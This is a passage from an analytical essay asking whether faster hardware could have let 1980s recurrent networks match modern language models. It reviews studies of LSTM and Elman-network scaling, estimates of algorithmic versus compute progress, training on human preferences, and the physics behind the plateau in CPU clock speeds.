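Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM falls further behind as it gets more computation, while Danieli and colleagues at Apple found that it catches up. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different networks under the same name. Gundlach's team used LSTMs of the kind people used before 2017, with one recurrent layer and little else. Danieli's team made the LSTM one part of a modern network, using it to replace attention in a 32-layer transformer that kept its ordinary feed-forward networks, residual connections and normalisation. They also added a component from Mamba that combines neighbouring tokens before the recurrent layer, and they trained with a modern optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

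The Apple experiment therefore tests one old part in an otherwise new network, where it seems to work well. The experiment does not support the claim that a complete older design would work with modern computing power, because the new parts include fixes, such as residual connections, for the problems that held back the older networks.

The experiments also differ in scale, text and passage length, so the newer components around the recurrent layer may not fully explain why the results disagree. Still, the two results suggest that much of the older networks' disadvantage came from the components around that layer.

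### Elman's rule in a modern network

*M²RNN*, by Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing a 1980s design. They propose a new kind of recurrent layer and compare it with several others, including a plain, ungated one that uses Elman's update rule with tanh as the S-shaped curve. They ran the recurrence in order instead of using Newton's method because they think that letting each unit remember only its own state gives up too much of what a recurrent network can do, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds of Newton's method a new design will need.

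The largest models had seven billion weights and used about 1.1 billion of them for any one token. Training each model on 100 billion tokens took less than a day on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. Recurrent networks are less efficient because each step depends on the one before it, but people can now train them on a great deal of text.

| Recurrent layer or attention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Common-sense tests | Finding facts in a text |
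|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent layer | 17.65 | 60.6% | 19.4% |
| GRU | 14.80 | 64.4% | 25.2% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 65.2% | 37.9% |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.8% | 45.5% |

The plain layer did better than its reputation would suggest. Its average score on ten tests, mostly of common sense and simple knowledge, was only about one percentage point below the transformer's. Its perplexity was 45 per cent higher than the transformer's in smaller models with 410 million weights, but only 18 per cent higher in the large ones. This narrowing is the opposite of what one would expect from the LSTM curves, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the large models have a different structure.

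The plain layer's weakness was finding information in a text it had just read. In one test, which asks for details from documents about medical devices, the transformer answered 67 per cent of questions correctly and the plain layer less than 1 per cent. The GRU did only a little better, at 5 per cent, so gates alone don't solve the problem. The plain layer would probably have great difficulty telling a judge her name twenty messages after she gave it.

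A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token, while a recurrent layer has to fit the whole text into a state of fixed size. Mishra and colleagues measured how much the size of that state matters by changing one thing at a time in the smaller models:

| Forget gate | Numbers in the state | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| no | 1,360 | 33.45 |
| yes | 1,360 | 26.95 |
| no | 86,016 | 26.41 |
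| yes | 86,016 | 22.97 |

The forget gate helped about as much here as making the state 63 times larger. On another test, where the model must use a whole passage to predict its last word, the larger state helped much more. With both changes, the recurrent network had a slightly lower perplexity than the 23.32 of a transformer of the same size.

A faster computer could in principle provide the larger state by running a wider version of the same network. But in Elman's design every unit connects to every other, so the number of weights grows with the square of the width. A layer with 86,016 units would need about 7.4 billion recurrent weights, more than all the layers of Apple's largest LSTM combined. M²RNN avoids needing so many weights by storing its state as a set of small tables. Each table holds pairs of keys and values, much like those in attention, and the recurrent layer can look up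 a value by its key.

### What the old recurrence does better

Nonlinear recurrent networks are better than transformers at some tasks. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* reports results on fifteen artificial tasks in which networks are trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and then tested on sequences of up to 500. One task is to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol. A plain recurrent network got this right every time, because it only has to store one bit and flip it whenever the symbol appears. The transformer was right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Across all fifteen tasks, the plain recurrent network succeeded on four, the LSTM on five and the transformer on two.

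*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) describes another way round the step-by-step problem. Its network combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on up a tree until it covers the whole sequence. This takes about 11 levels for 2,048 tokens and does not need Newton's method. The network succeeded on six of the fifteen tasks, but unlike Elman's, it does not read from left to right, and Gaudreault and Mao have not yet tested it on ordinary language.

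Most other recent work moves further from the 1980s designs. xLSTM, which Hochreiter and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two kinds of memory cell. Mishra and colleagues explain that one has a large state but a linear update, while the other keeps the nonlinear update but has a small state. Maximilian Beck and colleagues reported in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) that xLSTM models of up to seven billion weights compare well with transformers over a wide range of training budgets. This is encouraging for recurrent networks in general, but large xLSTM models rely on the linear cells, which lack the nonlinear update that made Elman's network hard to run in parallel. *ParaTTT* (2026) takes the idea of guessing a whole sequence and then refining it, and applies it to a newer design whose memory is a small network that keeps learning as it reads.

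### The missing experiment

None of this tests the whole-package reading directly. The plain layer in the M²RNN experiments uses Elman's rule, but it sits in a 40-layer network with residual connections and normalisation, trained with a modern optimiser. For a direct test, someone would have to train a network with one recurrent layer of logistic units, starting from small random weights and using gradient descent with simple momentum, on as much text and with as much computation as a current chatbot gets. To be fair, the network should also get the kind of further training on good replies that Llama had. People would then judge it in a Turing test.

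The outcome would depend on how closely the training followed the original method. A faithful copy would use Elman's one-step training and the small random starting weights of the time. Sending the error back through the whole text and choosing the starting weights as Sutskever later did would be small changes to the program, but together they could make the network perform far better.

A full-sized test would be very expensive, and the results so far give little reason to expect it to succeed, but a smaller version would be cheap. Researchers could train Elman networks of increasing size on the same text and fit a scaling curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs in three days on eight graphics processors. If the curve flattened at a high loss, more speed would not help. If it kept falling, they could at least estimate how much faster a computer would have to be. I expect the curve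 for a faithful copy would flatten early because of the vanishing gradient, but I know of no experiment that has measured it.

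## How much of the progress came from faster machines, better methods and more text?

Laboratories in 1989 lacked text as well as speed. Even with one of today's supercomputers, they could not have trained an Elman network on as much text as a current chatbot gets, because nobody had that much text in a form a computer could read. Researchers who have tried to estimate how much of the progress came from faster machines, better methods and more text disagree widely.

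### The text of 1989

The Brown Corpus has about a million words. Around 1990, IBM's speech and translation researchers were using roughly 100 million words of English from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, and by 1992 they had 583 million words from various sources. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words if four tokens make three words. That is about 12 million times as many words as the Brown Corpus has and 20,000 times as many as IBM had in 1992.

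In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law that helps to show how much this matters. It separates the number of weights, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

A faster computer can train a larger network, which shrinks the second term but not the third. IBM's 583 million words are about 780 million tokens, which makes the third term about 1.33. Even an infinitely large transformer trained on them would have a loss of about 3.0, or a perplexity of 20. According to the same formula, a transformer with 210 million weights would match that loss if it were trained on 6.7 billion tokens. For Llama's number of weights and amount of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.8, or a perplexity of 6.

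The formula is only a rough guide here. Hoffmann's team fitted it to transformers trained on billions of tokens, with each token mostly used only once. Training on a small collection several times helps, but less with each pass.

A better objection is that children learn to talk from perhaps 100 million words or fewer. IBM had at least that many, so the amount of text cannot be a limit for every possible learner. But children also see what people are talking about and can ask questions, and nobody has shown that any 1980s algorithm learns nearly as much from so few words.

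Computers did eventually supply the text, because the web consists largely of what people typed on cheap machines over many years. One very fast machine in a 1989 laboratory would not have produced any of it. If the whole-package reading limits the old network to the text of its time, the shortage of text alone is probably enough to make that reading false. A defender who assumes the network is trained on modern text still has to show that speed could have made up for the missing methods.

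### Old programs on new machines

Researchers have directly compared the gains from better methods and faster machines for some kinds of program. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Johannes Fichte and colleagues on SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true. Fichte's team ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better machines.

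SAT solvers do not learn from text, so their progress could come only from faster machines and better methods. Language models also had more and better text each year, and nobody has run a full set of old models on new machines. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the contribution of methods statistically.

They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law like Hoffmann's, except that the effective sizes of the network and its training text each grow by a fixed factor every year. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same number of weights and tokens, the difference counts as the effect of better methods.

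In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 7.5 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that is 14.4 halvings, or about a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. They put the growth in computation over the same years at about a million-fold in the text and 17 million-fold in a chart. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold gain equally, methods account for roughly 40 per cent of the combined gain and computation for 60 per cent.

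The figure of 22,000 is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. A halving time of 22.5 months gives a gain of only about 28 times over nine years, while 1.7 months gives an implausible gain of more than a billion billion times. Ho and colleagues say they never saw a gain of even 10,000 times between actual models in their data.

Their division also does not separate the effect of faster machines from that of more text. Training computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model trained on twice as much text counts as having twice the computation. In their illustrative breakdown of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, 50 per cent came from more weights, 26 per cent from more text and 24 per cent from learning more from each token. The last figure may also include the effect of better text, because their method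 cannot distinguish better text from better use of it. On this breakdown, a faster machine with the old text and methods would have provided about half the improvement.

More recent models also seem to owe most of their improvement to computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the training computation of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the contribution of either the methods companies keep to themselves or those everyone shares.

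### Gains that grow with the computer

Gundlach and colleagues, whose comparison of LSTMs and transformers is in the previous section, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with and without each improvement. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold, because some of them did the same job.

They then estimated the gains for a typical large training run of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This brought the total to 3,360 times:

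| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of weights and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The better balance between network size and training text came from Hoffmann's scaling law. Kaplan's earlier law had led developers to build networks that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. For the same training computation of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, nearly nine times as much text.

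The benefits of the first two changes grow with the size of the training run, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This makes it harder to divide the credit between better methods and faster machines. Suppose a transformer is 30 times as efficient as an LSTM at one budget and 300 times as efficient at a much larger one. If developers switch to transformers and then spend several years only buying computers until they reach the larger budget, the transformer's advantage grows tenfold. An estimate based on dates, like that of Ho and colleagues, counts this growth as progress in methods, even though the methods did not change.

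Whether there is any progress at all can even depend on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

With little computation, better methods would have helped much less. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods from 2012 to 2023 could have given only a 20-fold gain. A Cray-2 running at its peak would have needed two months to do that much arithmetic. If its owners had received every method in the table, they could have trained a somewhat better model, but not one that came close to talking like a person.

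They might not even have noticed which methods were important, because the best ones bring only modest gains in small experiments. This supports Moravec's expectation that faster machines would lead to better algorithms.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. The paper suggests that people with a fixed amount of computation might instead develop methods that make ever better use of it. McCarthy would probably have agreed, and we can't rule it out from the last decade, because computing budgets kept growing throughout.

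The total of 3,360 depends on extrapolating from small experiments over about five powers of ten. The estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times larger. Better text might explain the difference, but Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has said the team does not claim that it must.

### Better text against better models

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment that varied text and methods separately. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest was UltraFineWeb, for which software selected the pages it predicted would improve a model.

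They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss depends on how predictable the text is and so would not give a fair comparison. They then worked out how much computation each combination needed to reach the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the computation by a factor of 12.0, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The difference probably came more from the text's quality than its quantity. By Hoffmann's formula, the best use of 10^19 FLOP is to train on about 7 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion, was large enough. In separate experiments, Subramanyam and Chen (*Scaling Laws Revisited*, 2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training text and found that a considerably smaller network could do the same job if the text was cleaner.

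Multiplying the two factors, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, which overstates the combined gain. When Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The tests also favour text that resembles an exam. Text that teaches a model to answer science questions may be less useful for teaching it to sound like a nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

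Patel and Han warn that their models were very small. Small networks have little capacity to waste on bad text, while larger ones may cope with it better and benefit from more text of any quality. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving too little training text. Patel and Han also think most improvements in model design shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because they mainly made larger computations usable. Without these improvements, gradients explode or vanish as networks grow, memory runs out, and training becomes impossibly slow. An experiment that stops at 10^19 FLOP misses most of that benefit.

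Their oldest recipe was already a transformer, so the factor of 3.7 doesn't include the effect of switching from recurrent networks. We can therefore learn very little from it about whether a 1980s design could have used the same text.

### Why the estimates may mislead

Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000 estimate, reviewed the evidence in 2026 for the research institute Epoch AI. Including their error ranges, the estimates he collected of how much the computation needed falls each year run from a factor of about 1.1 to 300. His best guess is that better methods and text now cut it by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That guess includes gains from the further training that models get after learning to predict text, which his earlier estimate left out.

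He criticises that earlier work for assuming that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill, which he calls potentially devastating, that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. He also finds his new guess of 10 times a year strange. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks better text and gains that grow with scale help to explain this, but he is not convinced that they account for the whole improvement.

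Producing better text can also take computation that goes uncounted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and used about 3 per cent of the computation. But researchers usually count only the small model's training, even though the large model had to be trained first.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical about methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he argues that the transformer was a major advance but that other changes to the learning algorithm have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He leaves out some improvements he considers important but hard to measure, such as handling longer texts. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's accounting, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence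 Explosion* (2026) gives an even lower rate of about 9 per cent a year for improvements that help equally at every scale.

Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that four factors multiply to give this reduction: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better text. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his view is consistent with it. He says he has never trained a language model.

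### Demonstrations and preferences

None of these accounts properly covers the training that turns a text predictor into a conversational partner. As with Llama, this training uses written examples of good replies and people's choices between pairs of the network's own replies. In a common version, a second network learns from these choices to give each reply a score:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

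If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the second network predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Further training then makes the first network more likely to write replies with high scores. The formula that converts the scores into a percentage is the S-shaped curve used in the 1980s, and backpropagation trains both networks.

Training on written examples and people's comparisons of replies can improve a model greatly with little data. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The written examples covered only about 13,000 prompts, but a faster computer would not have produced them. The comparisons also differ from ordinary text because they concern what the model tends to get wrong, so nobody can collect them before the model exists.

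The models that passed Jones and Bergen's test depended on this kind of training, since a persona prompt is useful only if the model follows instructions. A laboratory in 1989 could have paid people to write 13,000 replies, but it had no model good enough to benefit from them. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI review that training on human preferences would plausibly have been a waste of time even with GPT-2. OpenAI's small model was slightly smaller than GPT-2 but was trained on far more text, so GPT-2's size was probably not the main obstacle.

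### What the estimates imply for the claim

If the gain of 22,000 applied at every scale, the claim would look fairly strong. A machine 22,000 times faster could then make up for all the methods of 2014 to 2023, given enough text, and computers have improved by much more than that since 1989. The claim is much less likely to hold under Gundlach's accounting, in which an old design falls further behind as the computation grows. By the time a model has enough computation to hold a conversation, the gain from newer methods may be far larger than any researchers have measured.

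Patel and Han's result is less of a problem for the claim. A faster computer could easily make up for the factor of 12 gained from better text if there were plenty of worse text to train on, but in 1989 there was not.

If Byrnes is right, the transformer was the main recent advance in the learning algorithm, and changes since 2018 have together improved the algorithm less than tenfold. That fits the learning-rule reading well, because backpropagation did not have to change. It does not support the whole-package reading, because a 1980s network would not have the transformer.

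All these estimates start in 2012 or later, when researchers already had LSTMs, better starting weights and graphics processors. Nobody has measured how much computation it would take to make up for not having the methods developed between 1989 and 2012, or whether any amount would be enough.

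## Has the clock speed of a single processor stopped rising, and why?

For speed to make up for missing methods, computers have to keep getting faster, and a recurrent network especially needs serial speed. From the mid-1980s until about 2004, serial speed grew by roughly 50% a year, largely because clock speeds were rising. Clock speeds then almost stopped rising because a faster clock makes a chip hotter, and lowering the voltage, the usual remedy, no longer worked.

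### The record

Intel has sold desktop processors throughout the period, so its chips make a convenient record of clock speed. The speeds given from 2011 onwards are peaks that a chip reaches only briefly.

| Year | Intel processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 80386 | 16 MHz |
| 1989 | 80486 | 25 MHz |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 MHz |
| 1997 | Pentium II | 300 MHz |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 GHz |
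| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | Core 2 Duo | 3.0 GHz |
| 2011 | Core i7-2700K | 3.9 GHz peak |
| 2018 | Core i9-9900K | 5.0 GHz peak |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz peak |
| 2026 | Core Ultra "Plus" series | 5.5 GHz peak |

Clock speed rose about 240-fold between 1985 and 2004, or 33 per cent a year. Over the next twenty years it rose 63 per cent, or 2.5 per cent a year. At the earlier rate, a 2024 chip would have run at about 1,200 GHz.

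Clock speeds levelled off within two or three generations of chips. Ertl, in *CPU clock speed*, compares the fastest chips from successive manufacturing generations. Manufacturers name each generation after a length in nanometres, which falls as the parts shrink. From 500 to 180 nanometres, clock speeds roughly doubled with each generation. Intel's Pentium 4 then went from 2.0 GHz at 180 nanometres to 3.47 GHz at 130 and 3.8 GHz at 90, and stayed at 3.8 GHz at 65. Clock speeds also stalled at AMD, Intel's main competitor, which used a different design. Its fastest 65-nanometre chip was slightly slower than its fastest 90-nanometre one.

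In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues gathered specifications for 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and found that clock speeds had stagnated since about 2000. Karl Rupp's widely copied chart of fifty years of processor data shows clock speed flattening in the mid-2000s while the number of transistors keeps climbing.

The 6.2 GHz of 2024 is the maximum speed Intel (2024) gives for the chip. The chip has 24 cores, each a complete processor, and HotHardware's *Intel Core i9-14900KS Review* found that only two of them could reach 6.2 GHz, and only under a light load. When every core was busy, even those two ran at about 5.4 GHz. The chip could draw up to 320 watts with enough cooling. TechPowerUp's *Intel Core i9-14900KS Review* gives the fast cores a base speed of 3.2 GHz. That is roughly what a buyer can count on for heavy work within the chip's basic power limit, and a Pentium 4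 already ran that fast in early 2004.

Hobbyists can run chips much faster for a few moments. In May 2026 a Chinese overclocker got one core of a similar Intel chip to 9.2 GHz, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. He cooled it with liquid helium, at −269 °C, and people who attempt such records pick their chip from dozens or even hundreds. An AMD chip held the record from 2014 to 2022, at 8.72 GHz (Hofer, 2026, *9206 MHz*). The record has therefore risen by less than 6 per cent in twelve years, even among people who don't care about cost, power or how long the machine keeps running.

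Newer chips mostly have lower clock speeds than the one from 2024. Intel's next design peaked at 5.7 GHz and its 2026 refresh at 5.5 GHz, according to Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly*, which suggests that 5.7 GHz may already have been at the limit of stability. Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* reports a leaked specification that again lists 5.5 GHz for the Intel flagship expected in February 2027.

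AMD rates its best desktop chips at 5.7 GHz. Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6* reports rumours, not confirmed by AMD, that its next chips will pass 6 GHz. Those chips may use a manufacturing process designed for high clock speeds, but Hardwareluxx's *Zen 6 mit TSMC N2X* puts the process's advantage over the ordinary version at only about 10 per cent.

Outside the desktop market, IBM's 2025 mainframe runs at 5.5 GHz, the same clock speed as the one it sold in 2012. Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use to train language models, runs at about 2 GHz, well below a Pentium 4.

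"Plateau" is therefore accurate for the years from 2004 to about 2011, when Intel's clock speeds first fell and then recovered. For the longer period it is a slight exaggeration, since peak speeds have risen by more than half. But that is a rise of only 2.5 per cent a year, which is negligible compared with the growth before 2004.

### Faster programs at the same clock speed

Serial speed depends on clock speed and on how much the processor does in each cycle. It is usually measured as single-thread performance, which is how fast one core runs a single sequence of instructions. Most of the long-run figures come from SPEC, a set of test programs that manufacturers have used since 1989.

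The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that single-thread performance improved by more than 50 per cent a year until about 2004, and much more slowly afterwards. Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) calculated rates of improvement from 5,052 SPEC results. In 2019 John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, gave rates for a longer period.

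| Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | Hennessy and Patterson |
| 1996–2004 | 52% | Preshing |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | Hennessy and Patterson |
| 2004–2012 | 21% | Preshing |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | Hennessy and Patterson |
| after 2015 | 3.5% | Hennessy and Patterson |

These figures are approximate. Preshing drew his trend line by eye, and he mentions that an Nvidia scientist had estimated recent growth at only about 5 per cent a year. Better compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions, also raise SPEC scores. Danowitz and colleagues found that compiler improvements alone raised the score on one SPEC test 18-fold on the same Intel design. Some compilers also split a test across several cores, so Preshing left out the six tests that seemed to benefit most.

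Still, newer processors do much more work per cycle. In Preshing's data, a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004 scores 8.1, and a cheap 2.9 GHz Intel chip from June 2011 scores 31.7. The newer chip is 3.9 times as fast despite its slower clock, so it does about 4.3 times as much work per cycle.

Part of the gain comes from working on several instructions at once. A processor looks ahead in the program for instructions that do not need each other's results and starts them together. When it reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result not yet available, it predicts which way the program will go and continues. This takes a lot of circuitry for a modest gain in speed. Performance grows with the square root of the number of transistors in a core, according to a rule of thumb that fits the data of Danowitz and colleagues well, so doubling the transistors makes the core only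 about 40 per cent faster.

Larger caches help too. Fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, during which the processor may sit idle. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. The Pentium 4 in Preshing's table had about 1 megabyte of cache, and Intel's 2024 chip has 36 megabytes shared among its cores. As a rough rule, quadrupling the size of a cache halves the number of fetches from main memory.

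For a more recent figure, AMD's own announcements allow a rough calculation. The company claimed that its desktop designs of 2020, 2022 and 2024 did 19, 13 and 16 per cent more work per cycle than their predecessors. Its highest rated clock speed went from 4.7 GHz in late 2019 to 5.7 GHz in August 2024, a factor of 1.21. The total gain is

1.19 × 1.13 × 1.16 × 1.21 ≈ 1.89

or about 14 per cent a year. AMD had still not replaced the 2024 design on the desktop by December 2026, so the average over seven years is nearer 9.5 per cent. AMD chose the tests behind these percentages, which probably flatters its chips, but the slowdown to 3.5 per cent does not seem to have lasted.

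Compounding these rates suggests that a core of 2026 is between 10 and 20 times as fast as one of 2004. If speed had kept rising at 52 per cent a year, it would be about 10,000 times as fast. A job that took a day in 2004 and cannot be divided among several cores would now take 1 to 2.5 hours, compared with nine seconds under the old trend.

The stall in clock speed makes little difference to how fast a trained network can chat, since a person types only a few characters a second. It matters for training a recurrent network, which may have to read trillions of words. Processors can now do more work per cycle, but that won't always speed up training, because a processor that can start six instructions at once must still do them one at a time if each needs the result of the one before.

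### Where the heat comes from

A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, grouped into gates that each perform a simple logical operation. When a gate's output changes from 0 to 1, current flows in and charges the wire that leads to the next gates. When it changes back, the charge drains away and its energy turns into heat. How much charge a wire needs for each volt is its capacitance. The energy for each change is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, and the clock sets how many changes there can be per second, so

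power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Raising the clock speed by 10 per cent therefore produces at least 10 per cent more heat, and usually more, because transistors switch faster only at a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, power rises with the cube of the clock speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Because heat limits the clock speed, a chip can run two cores faster when the others have little to do.

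For thirty years manufacturers got round the problem by making everything smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if all the dimensions of a transistor shrink by some factor and the voltage falls by the same factor, the transistor becomes faster while the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) multiplies out the factors. A typical generation shrank lengths to 0.7 of their previous value, which gives the following numbers:

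| Compared with the previous generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per square millimetre (1/0.7²) | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Capacitance of each gate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Clock speed (1/0.7) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1.0 | 2.04 |

In the first column, each generation of chip has twice as many gates, which run 43 per cent faster, and the chip gets no hotter. In the second, the heat from each square millimetre slightly more than doubles every generation, reaching 35 times its original level after five generations.

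Freezing the clock speed only partly solves this. With the voltage and clock both fixed, twice as many gates, each with 0.7 times the capacitance, still produce 43 per cent more heat. If every gate kept switching as often per cycle as before, the clock would have to slow by 30 per cent each generation to keep the temperature steady. Designers have avoided slowing the clock mainly by having fewer gates switch at a time and by filling much of the chip with cache, which uses less power than logic.

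Real chips never followed Dennard's rule closely. Danowitz and colleagues report that processors ran at 5 volts until about the mid-1990s, partly because the other components in a computer did. After that, voltage fell only with about the square root of the transistors' dimensions. Clock speeds, meanwhile, rose much faster than the rule allows for. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about 4-fold and clock speed rose 200-fold. The number of gates per square millimetre grew by 16² and the capacitance of each fell by a factor of 16, so the heat from each square millimetre should have risen by

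16² × 1/16 × 1/4² × 200 = 200 times

It actually rose a little over 32 times, because designers found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. But these savings had stopped growing by the time of Danowitz and colleagues' study.

The National Research Council put the limit for cooling a chip with air at about 130 watts, and found no processors above it in 2010. The limit was less strict than it seemed, since desktop chips now on sale can use more than twice as much power. Under the cube rule, though, doubling the power raises clock speed by only about 26 per cent.

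### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the voltage further would have kept Dennard scaling going, but this was difficult because transistors do not switch off completely. Martin compares them to leaky valves in *Power*.

A transistor starts to conduct properly when the voltage on its control terminal passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds the electrons back. But electrons in a warm material have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. Lowering the barrier slightly lets many more of them through:

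leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / S)

S is the reduction in threshold voltage that makes the leakage ten times greater. At room temperature it is about 60 millivolts for an ideal conventional transistor and up to about 100 for real ones. It rises as the chip gets hotter, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 volts. One generation of Dennard scaling lowers it by 90 millivolts, to 0.21 volts, which makes the leakage 8 to 32 times greater. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that in a well-designed chip, leakage already uses about 30 per cent as much power as switching does. If leakage grew tenfold, it would use about three times as much power as switching.

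When chips ran at 5 volts, threshold voltages were much higher, and leakage was so small that it could grow tenfold several times before it mattered. Leakage therefore became a problem quite suddenly, although Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour would not scale.

Manufacturers could instead leave the threshold alone and lower only the main supply voltage. But a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply is above the threshold. Roughly,

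speed ∝ (supply − threshold)^1.3 / supply

Lowering the supply voltage from 1.2 to 0.84 volts makes a transistor with a threshold of 0.30 volts about 26 per cent slower. That cancels nearly all of the 43 per cent speed gain from shrinking it. Supply voltages have therefore stayed at around 1 volt for twenty years, though they rise well above that when a chip runs at its peak speed.

A different kind of switch might avoid the problem, but many of the proposed replacements also control electrons with an energy barrier. The National Research Council expected these to face their own power limits.

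### Shorter stages and slower wires

Smaller transistors account for only part of the growth in clock speeds before 2004. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that with faster gates alone, processors would have been running at only about 500 MHz in 2012, though the Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz more than seven years earlier. Most of the rest came from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, so that while one instruction is in the second stage, the next is in the first. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. The 80386 had two main stages, and the last versions of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty.

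A simplified example shows that there is a limit to splitting instructions into more stages. Suppose the work on an instruction takes as long as 100 gates switching one after another, and each stage needs another 3 gate delays to store its result and pass it on. With n stages, a cycle takes 100/n + 3 gate delays. Suppose also that the processor finishes one instruction per cycle, except that once in every hundred instructions it guesses a branch wrongly and loses n cycles emptying the pipeline and starting again.

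| Stages | Gate delays per cycle | Clock speed compared with 10 stages | Performance compared with 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 20 | 8 | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 40 | 5.5 | 2.4× | 1.9× |
| 100 | 4 | 3.3× | 1.8× |

Going from 40 pipeline stages to 100 raises the clock speed by more than a third but makes the processor slightly slower. The circuits that store results between stages also use power on every cycle, so the sensible number of stages is well below the number that makes the processor fastest. After the Pentium 4, Intel went back to shorter pipelines. Gates have continued to get faster, but signals now have to pass through more of them in each cycle, which is another reason the clock speed stalled.

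Pipelining also does little for instructions that depend on each other. If each instruction needs the final result of the one before, it may have to wait while that instruction passes through several stages. Dividing the same work into more stages does not produce the result sooner.

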